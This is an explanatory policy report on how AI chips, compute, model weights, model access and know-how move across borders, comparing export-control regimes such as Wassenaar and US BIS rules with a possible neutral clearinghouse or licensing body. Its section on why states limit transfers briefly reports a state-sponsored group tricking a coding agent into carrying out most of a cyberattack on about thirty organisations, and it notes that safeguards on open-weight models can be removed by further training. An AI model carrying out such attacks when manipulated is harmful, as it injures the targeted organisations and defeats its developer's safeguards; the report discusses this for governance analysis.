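# Could an international clearinghouse or licensing body govern the transfer of advanced AI?

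## What is transferred when advanced AI crosses a border

An international clearinghouse or licensing body would record, arrange or approve the movement of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) between countries. Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write text and code and carry out long tasks on a computer. At present, individual governments decide which foreigners may have this technology. Some coordinate through export-control regimes, in which states agree on a list of goods to control but each state licenses exports under its own law.

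A transfer is any act that gives someone in another country AI chips, computing power, a model, the use of a model, or the know-how to make these things. These acts have little in common. Shipped chips pass through customs, for example, but customs officers can't detect the know-how an engineer takes to a new job in another country.

### How chips, training, weights and access fit together

An AI model is mostly a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers produce the weights through training, in which they run enormous numbers of examples through the model and adjust the weights whenever its output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the heaviest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of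 millions of dollars.

Training turns chip time, data and expertise into a file of weights. Whoever holds that file can run the model on their own chips and decide who else can use it.

Running a model also takes chips, and the number depends on how much the model is used. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) estimates that a single copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips. Serving thousands of users takes thousands of chips, and most AI computing power goes into running models rather than training them. A country that obtains the weights but owns few chips could therefore run the model for a ministry or a laboratory, but not for a whole economy. A country with many chips but no weights could train its own model, if it had the people and the money, or download a published one. A customer who uses a model over the internet needs neither chips nor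 weights, but depends on the supplier for continued access.

### Why states limit transfers, and why they seek them

Misuse is the most immediate reason to limit a transfer. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed that a state-sponsored group had tricked its coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). A second reason is military advantage. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that states and arms makers increasingly look to civilian software and data for their weapons and intelligence systems. A third is unsafe development. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that an accident with a powerful system in one country could harm others,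 which gives a supplier reason to ask how well the recipient regulates its developers.

The reasons for wanting a transfer are just as serious. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that in a country without the best models, defenders fall behind attackers who have them, and firms fall behind competitors who use them. Another reason is independence. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, even though it had access to GPS and the United States was an ally, because Washington kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Advanced AI is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and dangerous uses, and these are often very similar. A model that finds flaws in software can help people repair them or break in, so a government that refuses access to attackers will sometimes refuse it to defenders too.

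### Six kinds of transfer

Chips are the easiest kind of transfer to picture, because the seller ships a physical object that the carrier and the customs officers on both sides can see. Sastry and colleagues consider chips the part of AI that governments can most feasibly control, because people can find, count and withhold them, and few firms can make them. A cluster of 20,000 of the leading chips of 2023 draws more than 25 megawatts, which is hard to hide, although a determined owner might put one underground or inside another industrial site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) supports the same judgement, with the caveat that the types of chip that matter could change.

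A supplier loses control of chips once it delivers them. It can refuse the next order, but it ordinarily cannot recall delivered chips, which keep working until they fail or newer chips make them uneconomic. The buyer cannot duplicate them. Like chips, the machines that make them are bulky and countable, but the machines matter more in the long run because a country that has them and learns to use them can produce chips without seeking approval again.

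A company can rent chips in another country and use them over a network, an arrangement known as remote access. The company sends data and instructions and receives results, so no chips need to cross the border. The data centre's owner knows which account is paying and how much computing power it uses, but can less easily tell what the customer is computing. Governments learn of that only if the owner monitors its customers and reports on them, which raises privacy objections. The owner can cut a customer off at once, but a customer who has already trained a model and downloaded the weights keeps them.

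The law has been slow to treat such rental as a transfer. As late as January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that licenses dual-use exports, did not consider cloud computing services to be exports, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). That month the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to let BIS regulate remote access. BIS then issued its own rule, which has been in force since November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS (2026) describes the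 aim as bringing protections on remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipment. The licence still applies to the chips, so the rule regulates rental only indirectly.

Model weights cross a border as a file. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fit on a single large hard drive. Perhaps only the sender and recipient know about the transfer. Brockmann observes that authorities see such intangible transfers far less easily than shipments of goods, and that proving a violation can require specialised audits with digital forensics. A sender can ask for the file to be deleted but cannot be sure that no copy remains, and every copy works as well as the original. Weights can also be stolen and taken across a border without anyone applying for a licence. The *International AI Safety Report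 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

A provider can give foreign customers access to a running model without sending the weights abroad. Customers send questions and receive answers through an app or through a programming interface that other software can use. The provider can see each request but may not know who is behind it. The espionage group of 2025, for example, used ordinary commercial accounts. The provider can also withdraw access quickly, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it switched off two models worldwide after a US export-control order.

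A customer with access to a stronger model can partly copy it through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Some researchers have tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 such examples. Distillation cannot by itself advance the state of the art, because it needs a stronger model to learn from, but the customer can keep the newly trained model after the provider closes the account.

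Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Almost nobody can track where all the copies go. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but people who have stored the file can share it again. They can also remove its safeguards by training it further, and the developer cannot force them to install a fix. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones at the end of 2025, so publishing weights can transfer capabilities close to the best available. Publication also fits badly with licensing, because a licence normally concerns a particular end user, the person or organisation that will finally hold the item, and publication has none. Approving or refusing publication is useful only before release.

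Know-how travels in papers, manuals and people. Export-control lists cover both "technical data" and "technical assistance", though they generally exempt basic research and anything already public. A government can see a journal article or a visa application, but it cannot see what an engineer remembers or take that knowledge back. The history of encryption suggests that know-how is hard to control. The US government failed in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm, and it largely dismantled its export controls on strong encryption by 2000, after the knowledge had spread through publications and free software. This comparison probably slightly overstates how hard AI know-how is to control, because a short paper can set out an encryption method in full, whereas running a training project on 100,000 chips takes a lot of practical skill. Woodward and Rogoyski remark that money alone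 does not buy the accumulated know-how of the leading laboratories. Such know-how is passed on through teaching and practice, which takes time.

| Transfer | What moves | Who can see it move | Can the supplier take it back? | Can the recipient copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and chipmaking machines | Physical goods | Seller, carrier, customs | No, but it can refuse further supply | No, though the machines can make more chips |
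| Rented computing power | Data and instructions in, results out | The data centre's owner | Yes, for future use | No, but the recipient keeps any model trained on it |
| Model weights | A file | Sender and recipient | Not reliably | Yes, perfectly |
| Access to a running model | Questions in, answers out | The provider | Yes, for future use | In part, by distillation |
| Published weights | A file open to all | Everyone sees the release, nobody sees every copy | No | Yes, perfectly |
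| Know-how | People, papers, conversation | Papers and journeys are visible, the knowledge mostly not | No | Yes, by teaching, often slowly |

A supplier can withdraw advanced AI from a customer only if it has kept the chips or the weights and sells access to them. A supplier state that is unsure of a customer therefore has reason to rent rather than sell. A customer that fears being cut off would rather own what it uses, and Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to keep lawfully obtained open weights, and the capacity to run them, as a fallback.

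### From recording a transfer to approving it

A clearinghouse receives, matches and passes on information about transfers, and may broker them, but cannot forbid them. A licensing body's approval is legally required before a transfer can take place. Five tasks form a scale from the lightest version of a clearinghouse to a licensing body.

Recording is the lightest role. States or firms report their transfers, and the body keeps the register. Ho and colleagues likewise put self-reporting at the least intrusive end of international monitoring, with the Paris Agreement on climate change as their example. Notifying goes a step further, because the body also passes each report to other members, perhaps with a warning. A body that brokers brings together those who want AI and those who can supply it, and helps settle the terms. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, does something similar when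 it negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies for poor countries. Ho and colleagues take it as one model for a partnership that would contract with AI developers for access. Certifying means checking a recipient or a product against agreed standards and publishing the result. Approving is the strongest role, because it makes any transfer without the body's consent illegal.

Suppose a state reports a planned sale of 20,000 AI chips to a buyer abroad. The international body reviews the report and objects, but the sale goes ahead. If the body is a clearinghouse, nobody has broken a rule, though the other members know about the sale and the objection and may respond as they like. If it is a licensing body, the sale is unlawful. The chips may still reach the buyer in either case, because a legal prohibition does not by itself stop a shipment.

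Certification blurs the line between bodies that can forbid a sale and bodies that cannot. A body that withholds a certificate does not forbid the sale, but states can attach their own consequences to the lack of one. Ho and colleagues cite civil aviation, where states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that lack certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization, and suggest that states could restrict AI imports in a similar way. If every important supplier state required a certificate for export, the certifying body would have much of a licensing body's power, though the legal prohibition would still be national.

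### What "neutral" could mean

People who want such a body usually want it to be neutral, which can mean several things. It may mean that the staff answer to the organisation and take no instructions from their home governments. In discussing a scientific commission on AI, Ho and colleagues call for a clear buffer between the experts and the policymakers. They also see a difficulty in having governments nominate the experts, as they do for the UN's climate panel, because AI has no scientific discipline as robust as climate science to hold political interests in check.

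Neutrality may also refer to the voting rules. One vote per state would let the many importing countries outvote the few suppliers, weighting votes by computing power would let the suppliers outvote the importers, and requiring consensus would give every state a veto. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a figure that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind the leading models, so no formula will look impartial to every state.

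A body funded by two or three governments must worry about losing their contributions, while one that charges a fee for each approved transfer has a financial incentive to approve. Location also matters, especially if the body holds a confidential register of who owns which chips, because the host country controls visas and premises, and its courts may be able to order access to the servers. Even if the body had independent staff and was based in a small non-aligned country, a supplier state might still be able to block any decision it disliked.

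## How export-control regimes work and what a neutral body would change

Governments already coordinate their controls on dangerous goods through four export-control regimes, all older than modern AI. Members agree on common lists of controlled goods and guidelines for judging exports, but each government makes its own licensing decisions. A neutral body would either take over part of this work or add another layer above it.

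### The four regimes

The Nuclear Suppliers Group dates from 1975 and covers nuclear equipment, materials and technology. The Australia Group (1985) covers exports that could help make chemical or biological weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) covers missiles and uncrewed aircraft that can deliver weapons of mass destruction, along with related dual-use items. The Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) succeeded CoCom, a stricter Cold War body, and covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods. Its list includes electronics, computers and sensors, so it comes closest of the four to AI.

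Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, writing in June 2026, describe all four regimes as informal groups that operate by consensus. The regimes have very little administrative structure. Australia acts as the informal secretariat of the Australia Group, France is the point of contact for the missile regime and Japan for the nuclear regime, and Wassenaar has a small office in Vienna.

A member proposes a new list entry. Technical experts work on the wording, including any performance threshold above which the control applies, and the entry goes on the list if no member objects. Each government must then write it into national law, because a regime's list has no legal force of its own. The lists still have influence beyond the membership. The EU builds its own binding list from them. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a 2024 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes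 that Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted controls similar to Wassenaar's without belonging to it.

A common list achieves little if a buyer refused by one member can buy from another, so members also tell one another about refusals. The nuclear, missile and chemical-biological regimes have a "no undercut" rule, under which a government that wants to approve essentially the same sale first consults the government that refused it. Wassenaar members have promised only to report such approvals afterwards.

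None of the regimes issues licences, inspects buyers or punishes violations, because their members never gave them the authority. National governments issue export licences and enforce them through their own customs officers and prosecutors. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 obliges states to control this trade, but each state still decides what its controls cover and how they work. Inspecting buyers would also require the consent of the countries they are in, and many of the buyers that worry members are in countries outside the regimes. International nuclear and chemical inspectors work for treaty organisations that the inspected countries have joined.

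### How Wassenaar works

Wassenaar's 42 members include the United States, Russia, Japan, South Korea, India, the United Kingdom and every EU country except Cyprus. China and Taiwan are not members. China applied in the 2000s, but the application stalled over members' concerns about China's proliferation record, and Beijing's interest declined.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding rules, the *Initial Elements* (1996), make the decision to transfer or refuse any item "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". Members must still share information with one another, and more of it for more sensitive items. For ordinary entries on the dual-use list, they report refusals in bulk twice a year, giving the destination, item, quantity and reason. For a shorter list of sensitive items, they report each refusal separately, preferably within 30 days and no later than 60, and report approvals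 in bulk twice a year. All these reports cover only exports to non-members, and members keep them confidential.

Suppose France refuses to sell a sensitive laser to a buyer outside the group. Italy can then approve the same sale without breaking any rule. If France refused within the previous three years, Italy must tell the other members about its approval within 60 days, but the laser may have arrived by then.

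Every decision the group itself makes requires consensus, from changing the lists to admitting a member. If each of the 42 members independently had a 95 percent chance of accepting a proposal, all of them would accept it with probability 0.95^42, or about 12 percent. At 99 percent each, about a third of proposals would still fail. The true odds are better because governments do not decide independently, and they bargain and reword proposals, but a single determined objector can still block any decision. The plenary that adopts changes meets once a year, and CSIS estimates that adding a new technology can take up to three years.

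The Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group, notes that Wassenaar's members have long disagreed over whether it should do more than collect and exchange information. It already does some of the work of a clearinghouse, as this report uses the term, but only for suppliers, and the countries that receive the goods have no part in it.

### Russia's veto and "Wassenaar minus one"

Russia belongs to every regime except the Australia Group. At Wassenaar's December 2022 plenary, ten months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, members failed to agree on the significant proposals from US allies. Russia has vetoed new list entries since then. The other members cannot expel it, because the rules contain no procedure for expulsion and creating one would need Russia's consent. Russia has also kept Montenegro out, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining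 international agreement on arms export control*.

The group can still agree on uncontroversial changes. In December 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), members updated or clarified entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also dropped some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The statement lists no new entry for quantum computers or advanced chips, which most members had been trying to add.

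When Russia vetoes a control they have discussed at Wassenaar, those members adopt matching controls in their own national law, a practice officials call "Wassenaar minus one". During 2024 France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Japan and Norway all introduced or expanded national controls, mostly on quantum computing and semiconductors. That September BIS added an incentive by letting US firms export a covered item without a licence to a country that has an equivalent control on it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies*. CSIS counted eleven countries that had introduced or announced such controls, though not every country qualified for every item.

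The EU had a harder time, because its member states belong to Wassenaar and the EU itself does not. The European Commission maintained that it had no authority to impose uniform controls independently of the regimes, except on surveillance technology. National lists covered the blocked items unevenly. Goods move freely inside the single market, so an exporter could send an item from a country that controlled it to one that did not, and export it from there. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports that the Commission called this "forum shopping". In September 2025 the Commission added the blocked items to the common list anyway. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025) has applied directly in all 27 member states since November 15, 2025, and the United Kingdom scheduled matching entries for December.

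A case from quantum computing shows how much the gaps could matter. Many quantum computers must be cooled almost to absolute zero by dilution refrigerators, which few firms make. The United Kingdom refused a licence for Oxford Instruments equipment intended for the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences, which then reportedly bought refrigerators from Bluefors in Finland before the Finnish controls were fully in place. The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026) takes this account from an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, whose researchers think the common EU list now makes a repeat less likely. But when governments match their lists outside Wassenaar, they must arrange separately to tell one another about refusals, because Wassenaar's duty to report them covers only items on its own common list.

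As of 2026, the states participating in "Wassenaar minus one" have similar laws but still no joint secretariat or voting rule. In the 2023 article *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed*, trade lawyer Wolf and Georgetown University researcher Weinstein proposed making such cooperation permanent through a fifth regime without Russia. They reported general support among policy specialists, but also objections that officials had no time to build it, that no country had a clear vision of what it should cover, and that China would retaliate against members. Bromley and Maletta note that proposals of this kind have made little progress. They add that Wassenaar remains useful even when it adopts nothing, because members worked through the quantum and semiconductor controls there before enacting them at home. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*,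 a chapter of its 2026 yearbook, found no significant effort during 2025 to dismantle the existing arrangements.

The United States has become less active in the Wassenaar Arrangement. In March 2025, its Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to the group's meetings. The next plenary is in Vienna in December 2026.

US allies' export controls cover AI hardware only in part. The EU's 2025 list includes "advanced computing" circuits, but the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* gives as its example the field-programmable logic device, a chip that users can reconfigure for different tasks. In early 2025, CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* found that no US ally, with the partial exception of Taiwan, had controls on advanced chips that applied to China as a whole. Decisions about exporting the leading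 AI chips therefore rest mostly on US law.

### How the lists treat AI models

Control lists divide the intangible parts of AI into software and technology, and Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI has examined how these categories apply to models. Software needs a licence if the list names it, or if its makers "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology, meaning the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, needs a licence only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach the controlled performance or function.

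Catch-all controls cover unlisted items bound for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. Software and information already in the public domain are generally exempt.

A first case is a closed, general-purpose model that writes text and code and can interpret images. Its developer wants to send the weights to a foreign bank. The regimes' control lists have no entry for such a model. The developer did not design it for any listed item, so it is not controlled as software. It is probably not controlled as technology either. An engineer could use it to help design a controlled radar, but the radar's performance does not depend on it. The catch-all does not apply to a bank, though it would apply to a missile programme. The developer therefore needs no licence under the common rules. If it had published the weights,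 the public-domain exemption would normally be enough by itself to exempt them.

A government can go further on its own. In January 2025, under a rule that is now defunct, BIS created a list entry for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. BIS used computation as a proxy for a model's capability, so it did not have to ask what the developer designed the model for.

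An arms company developing a targeting model might collect drone footage, have analysts label the tanks and missile launchers in it, train the model to pick them out, and build it into a weapon's fire-control system. The military purpose is visible at every stage because the company chose the goal, labels and categories to serve a weapon. Wassenaar's separate list of military goods has entries for both software and technology, and the trained model very likely falls under one of them. The labelled footage may also count as controlled technology. The basic learning algorithm remains uncontrolled because it has so many other uses that it would rarely count as "required" for the weapon. Brockmann points out that arms makers often produce or commission their own training data, which makes such cases easier to classify.

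Most hard cases fall between these two examples. If a contractor downloads an exempt open-weight image model and trains it further on a few thousand military pictures, the altered model probably needs a licence. Or an army could buy an off-the-shelf program that recognises vehicles for traffic surveys. It might do much of what the arms company's model does, even though nobody specially designed it for a weapon. States also differ in how strictly they read "specially designed", so two governments could classify the same file differently.

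The lists thus sort models mainly by their intended purpose. This suits a targeting system, but it misses a general-purpose model that is dangerous because of the breadth of its abilities. Brockmann suggests that states say more clearly which end uses should trigger controls (fully autonomous weapons might be one), publish guidance on the disputed terms, and add entries for particular sensitive systems such as facial recognition. He does not favor controlling everything with a possible military use, because that would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. An international body for the most capable general-purpose models would need a different trigger, such as computing power or test performance, and the regimes have not agreed on one.

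### Three arrangements compared

The table compares an export-control regime, using Wassenaar as the model, with two kinds of neutral body, a clearinghouse and a licensing body. Neither exists for AI, so their columns describe what each would typically involve.

| | Export-control regime | Clearinghouse | Licensing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a transfer? | The exporting state | The exporting state, with the body's information in hand | The body, though the exporting state may also keep a right to refuse |
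| By what vote? | None on individual sales; consensus on lists and members | None on individual sales; members vote on reporting rules | A vote of a governing board, or a staff decision under rules the board has set |
| Who belongs? | Mostly supplier states, admitted by consensus | Suppliers and recipients | Suppliers and recipients, including every major supplier |
| What is binding? | National law; the regime's own commitments are political | A duty to report, if members accept one | The body's refusal, and any conditions on its approval |
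| What information do members share? | Refusals and some approvals, in confidence | Reports of transfers from both ends | Full applications, with end user, end use and security arrangements |
| Who verifies? | Each exporting state, as far as the recipient allows | The body compares reports, and inspects only if members agree | The body's inspectors, or national ones it has accredited |
| Who punishes? | The exporting state, under its own law | Each state, if it chooses | National courts and governments, acting on the body's findings |

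The two columns for neutral bodies leave many design choices open, and older institutions suggest how those choices work out. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compared Wassenaar with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons agreements and found that the inspecting agencies avoid requiring unanimity and reserve seats for technically advanced countries. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has 35 members, 13 of them from countries with advanced nuclear technology. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a 41-member council that generally decides by a two-thirds majority, so it can act over the objection of one hostile member, which Wassenaar cannot.

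Under the OPCW's rule on surprise inspections, a member that suspects another of cheating can request an inspection at 12 hours' notice. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. A licensing body could similarly let a sale proceed unless enough members object, or block it unless enough members approve. The choice of default could matter as much as the size of the majority required.

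The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can go wrong when a body relies on what states say about themselves. It has no inspectors. Members file annual reports on their laboratories and other activities, and a support unit of three full-time staff helps manage the process. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 workers, which the outside world learned about from defectors. A clearinghouse for AI chips would start from a somewhat better position because it could compare the exporter's report of a sale with the importer's, whereas no second country had a matching record of a Soviet laboratory. That check would fail if both governments wanted to hide the sale, or if the chips never crossed a border.

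Even the inspecting agencies leave punishment largely to others. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in April 2021 over its use of chemical weapons, but Russia's vetoes protected Syria in the UN Security Council. The IAEA can report a violation to the Council but has no sanctions of its own. A licensing body for AI would probably be in the same position. It would also have to rule on each commercial sale, which neither agency does, since their job is to check whether states keep their promises.

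### One sale under each arrangement

Suppose an American firm has designed one of the most powerful AI chips, and a factory in Taiwan has made 20,000 of them. The buyer is a company with a data centre in a third country. According to the Compute Law Blog, US rules require a licence for sending such chips to certain groups of countries, and this country is in one of them.

The Wassenaar Arrangement currently has little role in controlling sales of AI chips from Taiwan. The US controls on these chips cover items outside the multilateral lists, as CSIS notes, and Taiwan does not belong to the arrangement. Taiwan applies its own export law. US law also applies to the chips because it extends to some foreign-made goods that depend on US technology, software or equipment. The US Bureau of Industry and Security therefore examines the buyer, destination and intended use, and it can stop a sale even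 if the chips have never been in the United States.

If BIS refuses, it may tell other Wassenaar members but has no duty to, because the chip is not on their common list. Another government could then receive an application from the same buyer without knowing about the refusal. If BIS approves, it can attach conditions, including limits on sending the chips on to another country (re-export). But US officials who later want to check the data centre need the cooperation of its host government, which no regime requires.

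A clearinghouse would leave BIS and Taiwan with their powers and give them more information. The United States would report the application, Taiwan the planned shipment, and the importing country the arrival. The clearinghouse's staff might discover that another member had refused the same buyer under a different company name, and warn both governments before the chips left the factory. If Taiwan reported 20,000 chips sent and the importing country reported 17,000 received, the staff could ask about the missing 3,000 but could not order anyone to find them. The reports also would not show what the buyer was computing or whether it had rented the chips to someone else.

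With a licensing body, the seller would apply to the body for approval, and shipping without it would be unlawful in every member state. The body's staff would examine the buyer's ownership and the data centre's purpose and security. A board, or officials acting under its rules, would then decide whether to approve the sale, perhaps on condition that inspectors could count the chips each year.

The outcome depends on whether the United States has kept its own licence requirement. If it has, the chips ship only when both BIS and the body approve. If BIS approves and the body refuses, Washington must stop an American company from making a sale that Washington itself considers safe. If BIS refuses, the chips stay in Taiwan even if the body approves. The body's only power is therefore to block sales that BIS would allow. The buyer's government, which may have joined the body to get a fairer hearing,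 would gain very little from its vote.

Recipients would gain more if the treaty limited the grounds on which suppliers could refuse an approved sale, or required them to explain a refusal. Supplier states would then give up real power over who gets their chips. What each side gains and gives up therefore depends on whether the international licence is added to the national one or replaces it, and a proposal that does not specify which is hard to assess.

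### What a neutral body adds and what it loses

The largest change a neutral body would make is to include recipient countries. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce stringent export controls, while nearly 150 are in a "grey zone" with weak oversight. Goods often pass through such countries to a place, user or use that nobody approved, which is known as diversion. A neutral body could ask these governments for records that a suppliers' club does not receive, though how much this helps depends on the governments' honesty and capacity. Membership alone does not prevent diversion. WorldECR lists Türkiye, a member of Wassenaar, among the routes by which Western components still reach Russia.

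A licensing body could also prevent what happened with the quantum refrigerators, where one government refused the sale and another supplier made it. A refusal would bind all members on the same day. But the item would still have to be on the body's list, and Wassenaar's members have failed to agree on what to list. Majority voting would remove each member's veto, but a supplier that lost an important vote might leave.

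Bromley and Maletta would probably put more weight on legitimacy. The regimes' controls apply to all destinations and are based on shared security reasons, but Bromley and Maletta worry that this basis is eroding. The United States has bargained with export controls in trade talks with China, and China has used its own controls to retaliate against the United States and punish Japan. A body that judged every applicant by the same published criteria would at least make it harder to present a trade dispute as a security decision.

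Some supplier states see neutrality as a problem because it would prevent controls aimed at a particular country. Wassenaar's founding text promises that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states", and Wolf and Weinstein cite this as one reason it cannot deal with China's use of civilian technology for its military. Their objection would apply at least as strongly to a neutral body with China on its board. Such a body could plausibly stop sales to a terrorist group or a poorly secured data centre, but it could not try to keep one of its own leading members behind. Much of the disagreement over a neutral body is about which of these two purposes controls should serve.

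Multilateral controls are also slower to update. The United States restricted AI chips in October 2022, and chip designers such as Nvidia responded by selling China slightly slower ones that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judged "nearly comparable" for training models. BIS closed that gap in October 2023. The Wassenaar Arrangement can take up to three years to add a new entry, so under its process the gap could have stayed open until late 2025. A neutral body could move much faster if its technical staff were allowed to adjust the thresholds between meetings, but governments would have to accept that international officials could close a market worth billions of dollars to their companies without a vote.

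Intelligence sharing would suffer most under a neutral body. CSIS reports that many people consider small coalitions better at exchanging information and making timely decisions. Wasil and colleagues note that some observers already regard Russia's participation in Wassenaar as a way to gather intelligence. Applications to a licensing body would reveal more than Wassenaar's brief notices, since they would describe who was building large data centres and how the builders protected them.

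Secret evidence against a buyer raises a related problem. If a government learns from an informant that a buyer is a front for another country's army, it can now refuse the licence quietly. With an international board, it would have to reveal what it knew to the other members, who might include that army's government, or ask them to take its word. A rule letting members block a sale without giving reasons would protect the informant, but it would also give every member a veto like the one Russia has at Wassenaar.

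## The view that supplier states should keep the decision

Some specialists would leave decisions about AI transfers to supplier states, partly because those decisions can rest on secret evidence. Supplier states are the countries whose firms make something that others need for advanced AI and cannot easily get elsewhere. On this view, each supplier state should decide alone or with a few trusted allies, and the governments it is guarding against should have no vote.

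### What a supplier state can do

The clearest example of a supplier's leverage is a deal with G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. In 2023 the United States extended its chip controls to several countries outside China, including the Emirates, partly because officials feared that Chinese institutions were using American chips through data centres abroad. G42 wanted chips from Nvidia, the leading designer. According to Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), G42 gave up its holdings in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner in exchange for access. A neutral body could hardly have made the same deal, because a board that included China would not require a buyer to remove Chinese equipment.

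Such leverage lasts only while the buyer has no other supplier. US officials argued in January 2025 that China could not yet export many advanced chips because it could not meet its own demand, and the Carnegie Endowment accepted that this gave Washington substantial leverage for the time being.

Supplier states can also act quickly and quietly. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells only that company that it now needs a licence for particular products or customers. BIS does not have to publish a rule or explain its evidence to anyone abroad. It sent Nvidia such a letter in 2025 about sales to China, according to *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. When BIS does publish a rule, it can bring it into force the same day and invite comments afterwards.

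The G42 negotiations, however, took months and frustrated most of the people involved. A supplier state can refuse a transfer in an afternoon, but it may take as long as any international board to agree on the conditions for approving one.

### How the United States decides on a chip sale

An American exporter first checks its chips against the US control list, which sorts chips mainly by computing performance. It then checks the destination, where the buyer and its parent company are headquartered, and how the buyer will use the chips. If any of these triggers a licence requirement, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy.

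For some destinations, BIS presumes it will refuse an application, and for others it reviews each application case by case. This starting point often matters more than the control list. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, from presumed refusal to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. The H200 stayed on the list, but sales that had been almost impossible became negotiable.

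The Federal Register (2026) lists several conditions the exporter must meet. The sale must not leave American customers short of chips or take factory capacity they need. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its customers to keep unauthorised users from using the chips remotely. An independent laboratory must test the chips before export.

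The customer screening and the laboratory test are security measures, but the guarantee of supply for American customers is closer to industrial policy. Supporters of national control would see nothing wrong with a government looking after its own firms. A buyer in a third country, however, has reason to doubt that such a government will judge the buyer's application on security alone.

### From the first chip controls to the diffusion framework

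The current controls began on October 7, 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes them as covering advanced chips, computers containing them, chipmaking equipment, and certain uses in supercomputers and chip factories. A year later, BIS extended the controls to slightly slower chips and to more countries. From November 2023 it also required a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, even if the branch receiving the chips was elsewhere.

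BIS seems to have enforced that last requirement poorly. On May 31, 2026, it had to restate the requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, took the guidance as an admission of failure. Its *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) concludes that American firms may have sold an unknown number of advanced chips to Chinese companies for more than a year.

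The most ambitious scheme was the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion," which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. It sorted countries into three tiers. Officials wanted standard terms for the whole world to replace slow individual bargains like the one with G42.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| One | 18 close allies, including the United Kingdom, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | Essentially unrestricted |
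| Two | Most of the world, including India and almost two dozen NATO members | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027, or twice that with a US agreement |
| Three | Adversaries, including China | Effectively none |

Companies could earn better terms than their countries. A cloud provider from a tier-one country could get blanket permission to build data centres almost anywhere if it met security standards and kept no more than a quarter of its computing power outside tier one and no more than 7 percent in any single tier-two country. American providers also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. A firm from a tier-two country could apply for a national version of this permission by making commitments on physical security, cybersecurity and human rights, and its imports would then not count towards the country's cap. The framework thus used American cloud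 companies, and a few approved local ones, as gatekeepers.

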